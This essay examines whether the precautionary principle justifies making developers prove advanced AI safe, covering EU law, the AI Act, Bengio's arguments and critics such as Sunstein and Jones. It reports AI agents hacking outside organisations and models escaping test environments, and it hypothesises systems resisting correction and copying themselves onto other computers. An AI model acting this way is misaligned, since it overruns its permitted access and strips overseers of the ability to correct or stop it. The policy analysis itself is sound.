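# The Precautionary Principle and the Burden of Proving That Advanced AI Is Safe

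## What the precautionary principle means and how EU law applies it

The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding how to respond to a possible danger when the science is unsettled. Under its most familiar form, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. German lawmakers introduced it in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle", while drafting rules on air pollution. Governments wrote it into environmental treaties from the 1980s onwards, and the European Union adopted it in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a study for the European Parliament, traces this history and notes that no definition is universally accepted.

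Most applications of the principle concern things like chemicals, fish stocks and animal feed. Some writers on AI risk, most prominently the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now apply it to advanced AI and conclude that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they train or deploy it. The familiar form of the principle does not support that conclusion, because it does not specify who has to prove what.

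### A weak and a strong version

The weak version holds that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to postpone protective measures. It is usually quoted from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying "cost-effective measures". A government that wants to act must still identify the threat and choose a measure worth its cost, and the company whose product is suspected need not show anything.

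Under the strong version, an activity that threatens serious harm should not go ahead until its proponent shows that it is safe enough. The usual source for this version is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which came out of a meeting in Racine, Wisconsin. Much like Rio, the statement calls for precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect. Unlike Rio, it also places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public".

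The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence, and whoever carries it loses the decision if the evidence is insufficient. When the evidence is good, it hardly matters who carries the burden. Suppose toxicologists study a solvent for five years and still cannot tell whether it causes cancer. A regulator following the weak version of the precautionary principle may restrict the solvent or leave it on sale. Under the strong version, the same findings keep the solvent off the market, because its maker has not shown it to be safe.

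The Wingspread participants also dropped two of Rio's limits. They did not require that the threatened harm be serious or irreversible, or that measures be cost-effective, though they wanted people to examine every alternative, including no action. They also did not specify how much proof is enough. Bourguignon ranks readings of the principle from minimal to maximal, and at the maximal end uncertainty obliges lawmakers to restrict an activity until someone proves that it poses no hazard. Nobody could prove that a car or a kitchen knife poses no hazard. Proving that something is safe enough is easier, so an objection to the maximal reading may not defeat the strong version. According to Bourguignon, most experts think the principle as such does not call for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

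### The Commission's 2000 Communication

The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with environmental policy and do not define it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (February 2000) how it meant to use the principle. The document is guidance and changes no legislation. It extended the principle beyond the environment to human, animal and plant health, and set out the order of steps for applying it.

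Someone must first identify a potentially harmful effect of a product, process or phenomenon. Scientists then evaluate it as completely as the data allow: they identify the hazard, determine how severe its effects are and how those effects depend on the dose, estimate how many people or ecosystems it will reach, and combine these findings into an estimate of the risk. Precaution applies only if this evaluation leaves the risk undetermined because the data are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise. The Commission set a fairly low threshold for this. Authorities may not use a lack of causal proof or of a known probability to justify inaction, and they should take account of a minority scientific view held by credible scientists. However, they may not use precaution to justify an arbitrary decision.

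Authorities then make a political judgment about whether the risk is acceptable to the society exposed to it. They may do nothing, fund research, warn the public, or ban the product. Up to this point, the Communication states the weak version of the principle, since it permits precaution but does not require any authority to act.

An authority that does act has to meet five conditions, which the Commission took over from ordinary risk management:

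- The measure must be proportional to the level of protection the authority has chosen, and it must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response. Authorities should consider less restrictive alternatives, and they should count harms that will surface only in ten or twenty years or fall on future generations.
- It must not discriminate: comparable situations get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
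- It should be consistent in scope and nature with measures in equivalent areas where the science is complete.
- The authority must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, in the short and the long term. An economic analysis belongs here where it is feasible, but public acceptability counts too, and the protection of health outweighs economic considerations.
- The measure must stay open to review. It lasts as long as the science remains incomplete and the risk too high, so new findings end it, whatever the calendar.

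The Commission dealt with the burden of proof last. The EU and many other countries require prior authorisation for medicines, pesticides and food additives, so nobody may sell these products until a public authority has approved evidence of their safety. The law treats such a substance as hazardous until its maker has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The authority cannot legally approve the substance, except for tests, while the risk to health is too uncertain to evaluate. This is the strong version of the principle, and it has long applied to a few classes of product.

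Elsewhere, consumers and their associations must usually demonstrate that a product on the market is dangerous, according to *The precautionary principle*, the official EU summary on EUR-Lex. A precautionary measure may shift that burden to the producer, manufacturer or importer, but only case by case, because in the Commission's words this "cannot be made a general rule".

A proposal to make AI developers prove safety would therefore add one more product class to an existing list, which is a smaller step than inventing a new legal idea. Lawmakers would still have to justify it for AI in particular, because the EU's general doctrine of precaution does not by itself place the burden of proof on developers.

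### What the courts added

The EU courts began applying the principle before the Communication appeared. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on British beef exports during the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, holding that EU institutions could protect health without waiting for the reality and seriousness of a risk to become fully apparent. The minimum evidence needed for such a measure remained unclear until the Court of First Instance decided *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99) on 11 September 2002.

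Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. The Council of the EU withdrew the drug's authorisation in 1998, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, that the resistance would pass to humans, and that related antibiotics would then stop working for patients. Nobody had shown conclusively that using virginiamycin in feed produced resistance in people, and the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that there was no immediate risk. According to a case summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, Pfizer argued that the EU institutions had made errors in assessing and managing the risk and had misapplied the precautionary principle. It also argued that they had given inadequate reasons and breached its legitimate expectations. The court rejected every claim.

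The court upheld the ban because it did not require the missing proof. According to the case note *Precautionary Principle*, the judges held that a risk assessment need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", nor of how serious the harm would be. If the court had required such evidence, the Council could have acted only after patients had developed the resistant infections the ban was meant to prevent. The judges also left it to the institutions to decide what probability and severity of harm society should tolerate.

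They also set a lower limit. A preventive measure may not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on "mere conjecture" that has not been scientifically verified. Without that limit, an authority could ban anything, because no maker can rule out every imaginable harm. The standard therefore lies between conjecture and proof, and in *Pfizer* the Council had to meet it. The company lost, but it never had to prove virginiamycin safe, so the case directly supports only the weak version of the principle.

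Two months later, in *Artegodan v Commission*, the same court called precaution a general principle of Community law. It said the principle requires authorities to prevent "specific potential risks" to public health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests before economic ones. Including safety extends the principle beyond the health and environmental fields of the Communication, which would make it easier to apply to AI. But because the risks must be "specific", anyone who invokes the principle against a future AI system would have to name the harm and bring some evidence for it.

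### The AI Act and models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, grew out of European product safety law. It has separate rules for general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks) and a stricter tier for those with "systemic risk", which roughly covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A model belongs in that tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) puts the number of models above that threshold at around twenty-five.

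A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue to the Commission that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. This reverses the burden of proof, but only on how the model is classified. A provider whose argument fails takes on extra duties but may still release the model.

The provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing such a model. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The systemic risks the Commission lists in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control, where people can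 no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Like every provider of a general-purpose model, the provider must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had not signed as of May 2026. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions.

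Under EU law, no official has to approve a model or accept a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before the model is released. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the provider does not have to wait for it to do so. In this respect the law is more lenient toward a frontier model than toward a new food additive. The provider bears one part of the burden of proof, which is producing evidence. It bears the other part, losing the decision when the evidence is insufficient, only if the Commission steps in.

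The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers, used in sequence. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require changes and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

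These powers are strong, but they apply mostly after the fact. An authority that must make the case against a model also needs enough staff to do so. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller, and cites a recommendation that the supervisory staff grow to at least 160 by 2030. The Commission has described informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its tool of first choice.

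The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Commission asked both developers how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. On 6 December 2026, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

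The incidents also matter for the *Pfizer* test, because agents that have broken into other firms' systems make the worry about AI outside human control less conjectural, although a contained hack is weak evidence about a catastrophe. They have also exposed doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the point. If the Act does not cover them, its precautions largely begin when a model is placed on the market, while the proposal to make developers prove safety extends to training.

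A later amendment, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left this part of the law in place. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The start of enforcement for general-purpose models did not change. The amendment also gave the AI Office exclusive oversight of AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, which adds to the office's workload.

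Legal scholar Martin Ebers criticises the AI Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. For example, an opaque neural network may diagnose more accurately than a system whose workings a doctor can follow. Under the EU's rules on medical devices, a manufacturer can defend the opacity by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks. It is unclear whether the same defence works under the AI Act, because the Act is about risks and their prevention. The Act does include benefits as one of several factors when the Commission amends the list of high-risk uses, but Ebers wants them to be a separate criterion. His criticism is reasonable by the standard of the 2000 Communication, which calls for comparing acting with not acting. However, the Communication addresses authorities choosing a measure, and Ebers's argument does not show that the Commission cannot weigh a model's benefits when it decides whether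 to restrict it.

Carey argues that "systemic risk" works as a proxy for uncertainty about what these models might do, and gives neither providers nor regulators a definite threshold of danger. The capability test is backward-looking because it compares a model with the most advanced existing ones, and the computing threshold can miss a smaller model that somebody connects to critical infrastructure. Some of these problems are unavoidable because precaution is for risks that nobody can yet determine. But a provider can at least calculate in advance whether a training run will cross 10^25 operations.

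In Carey's account, the harder problem is who decides what the category covers. The Act leaves much of that to the code of practice, which developers helped to draft, and to developers' own risk assessments. Carey expects developers to favour risks they can measure, and notes that a draft of the code moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that developers must consider to one for potential consideration. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They make the related complaint that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, starting with how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found.

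## The case for making developers prove safety

Under the AI Act, a developer may release a frontier model unless the Commission steps in. Yoshua Bengio wants the opposite default, in which nobody releases a model, or even trains it, until its developer has shown that it is safe. He has built the case in posts, papers and speeches since 2023. Put together, it runs:

1. Superhuman AI may come soon.
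2. Nobody can show how to control it.
3. The harm it could do might be irreversible.
4. The probability of that harm is unknown but not negligible.
5. So anyone who says there is nothing to worry about owes very strong evidence.

Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in June 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to cut his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to control them.

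The second premise rests largely on two kinds of failure, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. In misspecification, developers give a system a goal that can be read in ways they did not intend, and the system pursues one of those readings. In misgeneralisation, the stated goal is fine, but the system learns a different one that happens to produce the right behaviour in training and testing. Developers see nothing wrong until the system meets a new situation.

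An agent pursuing almost any goal will usually do better if it stays switched on and gains resources. A capable enough system might therefore resist correction and copy itself onto other computers, leaving people unable to undo the failure and try again.

Bengio made the demand for "very strong evidence" in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a July 2024 paper in which he answered his critics one by one. The demand sets a standard for sceptics' arguments but doesn't specify what a regulator should do with a model. Someone could accept all five steps and conclude only that governments should spend more on safety research. Placing the burden of proof on developers requires a further reason, which Bengio and two dozen co-authors had given two months earlier.

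### How the demand grew

In the 2023 FAQ, Bengio wanted to limit access to superhuman systems "that are not demonstrably safe", and only to those. That rule already resembles the strong version of the precautionary principle, because a system stays restricted while its safety is in doubt. But he did not say who would have to demonstrate safety or to whom, and nobody had built a superhuman system. He also listed monitoring, audits and licensing, and he wanted people to weigh the pros and cons of any preventive measure.

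Bengio, Hinton and colleagues explicitly put the burden of proof on developers in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They reason that testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because evaluators may have tested in the wrong setting, or later improvements to the model may bring the capability out. Governments might not build the expertise to do better quickly enough, whereas developers have long experience with their own systems. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues therefore argue that developers should demonstrate that their plans keep risks "within acceptable limits" set by governments.

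The proposal allows some risk, so it avoids the strictest reading of the principle. Bengio and colleagues also think it can win support from people who disagree about how far AI will advance, because a system with limited capabilities is easier to show safe. A sceptic who expects AI to stay limited should therefore expect the duty to place little burden on developers. This is a good reply to people who deny the danger, but it assumes that someone can tell a limited system from a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues warn in the same paper that developers often discover capabilities only after deployment.

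In his July 2024 post, Bengio made the more general claim that "scientific decision theory" leads to the precautionary principle, but he did not derive it. Standard decision theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which does not always favour caution. Suppose AI would double everyone's remaining years but carried a 5% chance of killing everyone. Counting only people alive today, the gamble yields 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 times the life-years of never building AI. It looks much worse to someone who counts future generations, or who could have the same benefit a little later at less risk. Bengio relies mainly on the option of waiting, so his conclusion depends on an assumption about what waiting would achieve.

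By February 2025, Bengio and colleagues held that when a risk is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown, "the precautionary principle must be applied". They cited its use in research on dangerous pathogens and in geoengineering. Their wording requires precaution rather than merely permitting it. They asked people to evaluate risks carefully before taking them and to avoid potentially catastrophic experiments, but they did not assign the burden of proof in that passage. They cited Bourguignon for the principle itself, and that study gives little support to reversing the burden.

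Bengio put forward his most demanding version on 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. With the recent hacking incidents in mind, he told the Council that developers should have to convince outside experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. He also called for licences, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for compulsory liability insurance. He said that companies must prove to the public that their products "will not be dangerous". Taken literally, that is close to the maximal reading, and no medicine could meet it. But his comparison with licensed industries suggests that he still has a tolerable level of risk in mind.

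Bengio's 2023 post already had an element of the strong version, and by May 2024 he was defending that version outright. He extended it from access to superhuman systems to developers' plans for frontier AI, and then to an explicit test before training. He had explained in the FAQ why training should be included. He worried most that an algorithmic improvement, once scaled up, could produce a sudden jump in intelligence. The people running the system would then have "something like dynamite in their hands" before anyone had decided whether to deploy it.

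### A formula for the risk

In the FAQ, Bengio broke the question of how likely a catastrophe is into four probabilities to help people judge it. All four assume that society makes no relevant change to its rules.

- **PA**: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **PB**: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
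- **PC**: given A, someone will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **PD**: given A, and given B or C, existing defences will prevent the catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle term is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose, for illustration, that PA, PB, PC and PD are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The middle term is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, and the whole product is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.044, a risk of 4.4%. If PD rises to 0.98, the risk falls to 0.44%.

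Multiplying (1 − PB) by (1 − PC) treats B and C as independent once A has happened. They probably aren't, since carelessness that allows one is likely to allow the other. With these values the mistake would be small. The risk would be 3% if B never happened without C, and 5% if the two never happened together. The estimate of PD matters far more and is the hardest to support with evidence, because nobody has yet defended anything against a superhuman AI.

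Bengio recommends averaging the product over the values that different experts give, so disagreement among experts does not bring the estimate down to the optimists' level. If half of the experts put PD at 0.8 and half at 0.98, and they agree on the other values, the average risk is 2.4%, more than five times the optimists' estimate.

He also claims that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. If every user is equally likely to cause a disaster, independently of the others, the arithmetic holds and the 4.4% falls to about 0.006%. That assumption suits deliberate misuse better than accidents. The few organisations that kept access would be the ones training the most powerful systems, and they could still lose control of one. Limiting access leaves that danger largely in place, whereas requiring developers to prove a system is safe before they train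 it is meant to address it.

### Pascal's wager

In Pascal's wager, an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet if there is any chance that God exists. Critics object that arguments about extinction reason the same way, so that a large enough loss would justify any precaution, however improbable the danger. Bengio replies that losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable and that the probabilities are not tiny, citing the median AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction-level harm.

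Bengio dates that survey to December 2023, but researchers answered it in October 2023 and the results made headlines in January 2024. The question concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the 5% covers more than extinction. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers in the survey answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The survey may have leaned towards alarm, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued. Researchers' answers also don't always reflect close study of the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to core ideas in AI safety.

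The survey's organisers, AI Impacts, ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon". The newer figures therefore come from other groups:

- Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated).
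- In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.
- *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 language models in place of researchers, and their median answer was 10%. The models learned from human writing, so this is hardly independent evidence.

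*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Their answers are views about policy, but they give no sign that concern has faded since 2023.

The Metaculus figure is probably the best recent one to compare with Bengio's 5%. It covers a narrower outcome and has a deadline, so 3% is close to the older number. People insure against much smaller probabilities, and at this level the comparison with Pascal fails. The comparison still applies for anyone who agrees with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose estimate is below 0.01% according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. If the other illustrative values in Bengio's formula stayed the same, existing defences would have to work more than 99.95% of the time to produce an estimate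 that low. LeCun would presumably dispute the other values too.

### Missing numbers and distant dangers

Some critics set extinction risk aside because nobody can quantify it reliably. Bengio concedes that there is no quantitative model like those climate scientists use. He trusts the 5% median "to some extent", roughly as he would trust economists' long-term forecasts, and does not think policy should rest on it alone. He also argues in the FAQ that being uncertain about a scenario is different from thinking it unlikely, and that when a scenario is plausible but its details are unclear, people should work on the details before dismissing it.

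This argument is right, and the EU courts took a similar view in *Pfizer*, where the Council did not need proof that the harm was real. But the argument supports only the weak version of the precautionary principle. The lack of numbers is also a problem for Bengio's own proposal, because a developer who cannot calculate the risk will struggle to show that it is within acceptable limits.

In 2023 Bengio disputed the argument that regulating AI is premature, just as nobody could have written airline safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. He answered that a technology with over 100 million users was well past that stage. He also pointed out that people had proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, and that rules on biological agents can work without naming each pathogen. In 2024 he stressed that laws and treaties take years or decades, while nobody knows when AI will match human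 experts at nearly every cognitive task.

His point about delay has held up well. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Over the same years, AI went from unreliable chatbots to agents that break into other companies' systems. The harder part of the objection is that early rules may target the wrong thing. Bengio accepts this is a real dilemma, and his preferred early measures (monitoring, capability tests, reporting) would be useful in many futures. A burden of proof leaves less room for error, because someone has to decide in advance what would count as proof.

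He also answers the objections that precaution means giving up AI's benefits and lets less careful rivals take the lead. The section on the case against covers these objections and his answers.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty: take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It fits precaution more closely than expected value does, but it would be absurd as a general rule, since it would keep people from ever crossing a road. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore confined it to certain cases, using conditions that he took mostly from John Rawls:

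- The people choosing have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The options they would reject have outcomes they cannot accept.
- The threats they consider are realistic. Gardiner added this condition to keep out far-fetched disasters.

Extinction counts as an unacceptable outcome. The recent incidents make loss of control a realistic threat, though they involved far less capable systems than the ones Bengio fears. The condition on probabilities is harder for him to meet. To answer the Pascal's wager objection, he needs the probability to be around 5%, but to use maximin he needs any estimate of it to be unreliable. He can meet both requirements if the evidence shows that the risk is not tiny but doesn't show how large it is, and the surveys fit that description.

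Most of the disagreement is about gains. A patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what advanced AI might deliver above a safe minimum. If the alternative to racing ahead were to do without such AI forever, the condition that people care little about those gains would fail. To meet it, Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. They argue that it could provide many of the benefits without the extreme risks. If it worked, people would give up much less by refusing to build superhuman agents. It is still a research plan, so the condition holds only for those who expect it to succeed or who don't mind waiting.

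Maximin also requires considering the worst outcome of waiting. If that includes a catastrophe that AI would have prevented, or a superhuman system built by a developer who ignored the rules, maximin may not favour precaution at all. It gives the most support to requiring proof of safety for systems that could plausibly escape human control, and much less to requiring it for every new frontier model.

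Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, nevertheless favours a large margin of safety where a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He still wants regulators to choose the cheapest measures that achieve their aim.

### The argument from international law

Druzin and colleagues, who are legal scholars, derive the burden of proof from international law. They argue that precaution is a general principle of that law, that it has spread from the environment to public health and hazardous technology, and that it therefore obliges states to regulate AI's threat to human existence. In a 2011 opinion, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to a state's duty of due diligence, which they held applies even where evidence is insufficient,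 if there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

The argument for placing the burden on developers in particular draws on a dissent by Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice. In 1995 New Zealand asked the court to reopen its case against French nuclear testing. Weeramantry argued that a party whose actions threaten irreversible damage should have to prove its case, because it may hold most of the information about the threat. States have occasionally accepted such a rule. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would not endanger people or marine life.

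The argument is weak as a statement of current law. Weeramantry was in the minority, and in the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010 the same court said it "does not follow" that a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this reading lacks sufficient international support.

The argument that developers should prove safety because they hold the information is stronger than the legal precedent for it. An AI company knows what it trained a model on, what its own tests found and what went wrong along the way, while outsiders know only what it discloses. That is a strong reason to make the company produce the evidence, but a weaker reason to rule against it when the evidence is inconclusive, because some of what a regulator needs to know may be unknown to everyone. Druzin and colleagues want AI products kept off the market until their potential harms "are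 fully understood", and developers do not understand their current models that well. To justify blocking a model that nobody fully understands, a government has to argue that wrongly approving it could do permanent damage, while the harm from wrongly delaying it could be repaired later.

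## The case against: lost benefits, slower innovation and risks created by delay

Opponents of requiring proof that advanced AI is safe reply that some of the harm from delay is irreversible. People may die before a delayed cure arrives, and a careful developer that waits may lose its lead to a careless one and never regain it.

### Risks on every side

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the precautionary principle incoherent and potentially paralysing, because there are risks on all sides of a decision. He had earlier made this argument against the strong version of the principle in an article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). If a government bans a genetically modified crop, it removes whatever danger the crop poses, but people who would have eaten the crop may go hungry. The ban therefore also threatens serious harm, and nobody has shown that the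 ban is safe. The same is true of approving the crop and of any compromise, so a regulator who applied the rule consistently would have no permissible choice.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because of several habits of mind, including loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain forgone. People count a death that AI causes as a loss but hardly notice one that AI would have prevented. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024), by the philosopher Rush Stewart, presents a related formal result. It extends earlier proofs that certain precise versions of the principle conflict with other criteria for good decisions, and shows that the conflict remains even when nobody can assign probabilities.

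The best reply to Sunstein's objection that the strong precautionary principle would rule out every option is that lawmakers apply it only to chosen activities and put the burden of proof on the proponent. The EU does this with food additives, and officials there don't have to prove that refusing an additive is safe. Because this system works, Sunstein's objection doesn't show that the strong version is unworkable, but it does show that lawmakers need a reason to scrutinise some risks more than others. That reason is easy to give for a food additive, because the public loses little if it stays off the market. It is harder to give for advanced AI, because the public might lose a lot without it.

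Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophic risks whose probabilities are unknown, and he calls this narrower rule the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. In the chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, he suggests that regulators facing such risks might do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. For other risks, he wants regulators to pay close attention to costs and benefits. A Lawfare article applies similar reasoning to AI and concludes that regulating now can be better than waiting for the costs and benefits to be quantified.

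Sunstein and Bengio therefore agree more about catastrophic AI risk than their views of the precautionary principle suggest. But the Anti-Catastrophe Principle doesn't specify who must prove what. Like maximin generally, it is also unclear how to apply if AI might prevent another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence would tend to lower the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined.

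### Innovation first

Castro and McLaughlin (2019) argue in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, that governments should follow an "innovation principle" instead of the precautionary principle. They say most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and regulate case by case where markets, courts and existing laws are not enough.

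Critics object to requiring proof of safety because trials before release are slow and expensive. A system that keeps learning might need approval repeatedly, and a start-up might not be able to pay for the proof. They cite a forecast by PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI could raise world output by 14% by 2030, and another that driverless vehicles could be worth $7 trillion by 2050. Both figures estimate the total value the technology might deliver, not how much of it a safety rule would cost.

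Castro and McLaughlin make an exception for nuclear power, where they accept the precautionary principle because a mistake can be catastrophic. Their examples of bad AI policy concern technologies such as facial recognition, delivery robots and driverless lorries, and they dismissed warnings about AI and human extinction as nonsense. Bengio could agree with most of what they say about delivery robots. The disagreement is about whether a mistake with frontier AI could be catastrophic too, which is mainly a question of fact, and the evidence on it has changed since 2019.

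### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's annual consumption, and that multiple rises as people get richer. In his model, people should keep using AI until the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

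In the model, how long society should keep using advanced AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing (economists call this log utility), society should continue for 40 years, by which time incomes have risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three. If extra income loses value faster, society should stop after 4.5 years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, growth is only five times the risk, and society should never start.

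In Jones's second model, people take a one-time risk when they adopt AI. He calculates the highest risk worth accepting, then repeats the calculation for an AI that also halves the death rate.

| How fast extra income loses value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

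Medical progress makes such a difference in the lower rows because longer lives are directly comparable with lives lost, while extra income matters less the richer people are. In the middle row, the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is almost exactly at the limit if AI brings only wealth, and far below it if AI also halves the death rate.

Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so these figures don't show that adopting it now is better than adopting it later. He says it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people consider extinction worse. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) added the option of a pause to the model, but a coding error hid part of the result. The corrected code, released in August 2025, shows that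 a pause is best in some cases.

Jones has since argued for a different kind of precaution, spending to reduce existential risk from AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if one gives no weight to future generations.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to bring the dangers of superintelligence to public attention, now stresses what people would lose without it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing.

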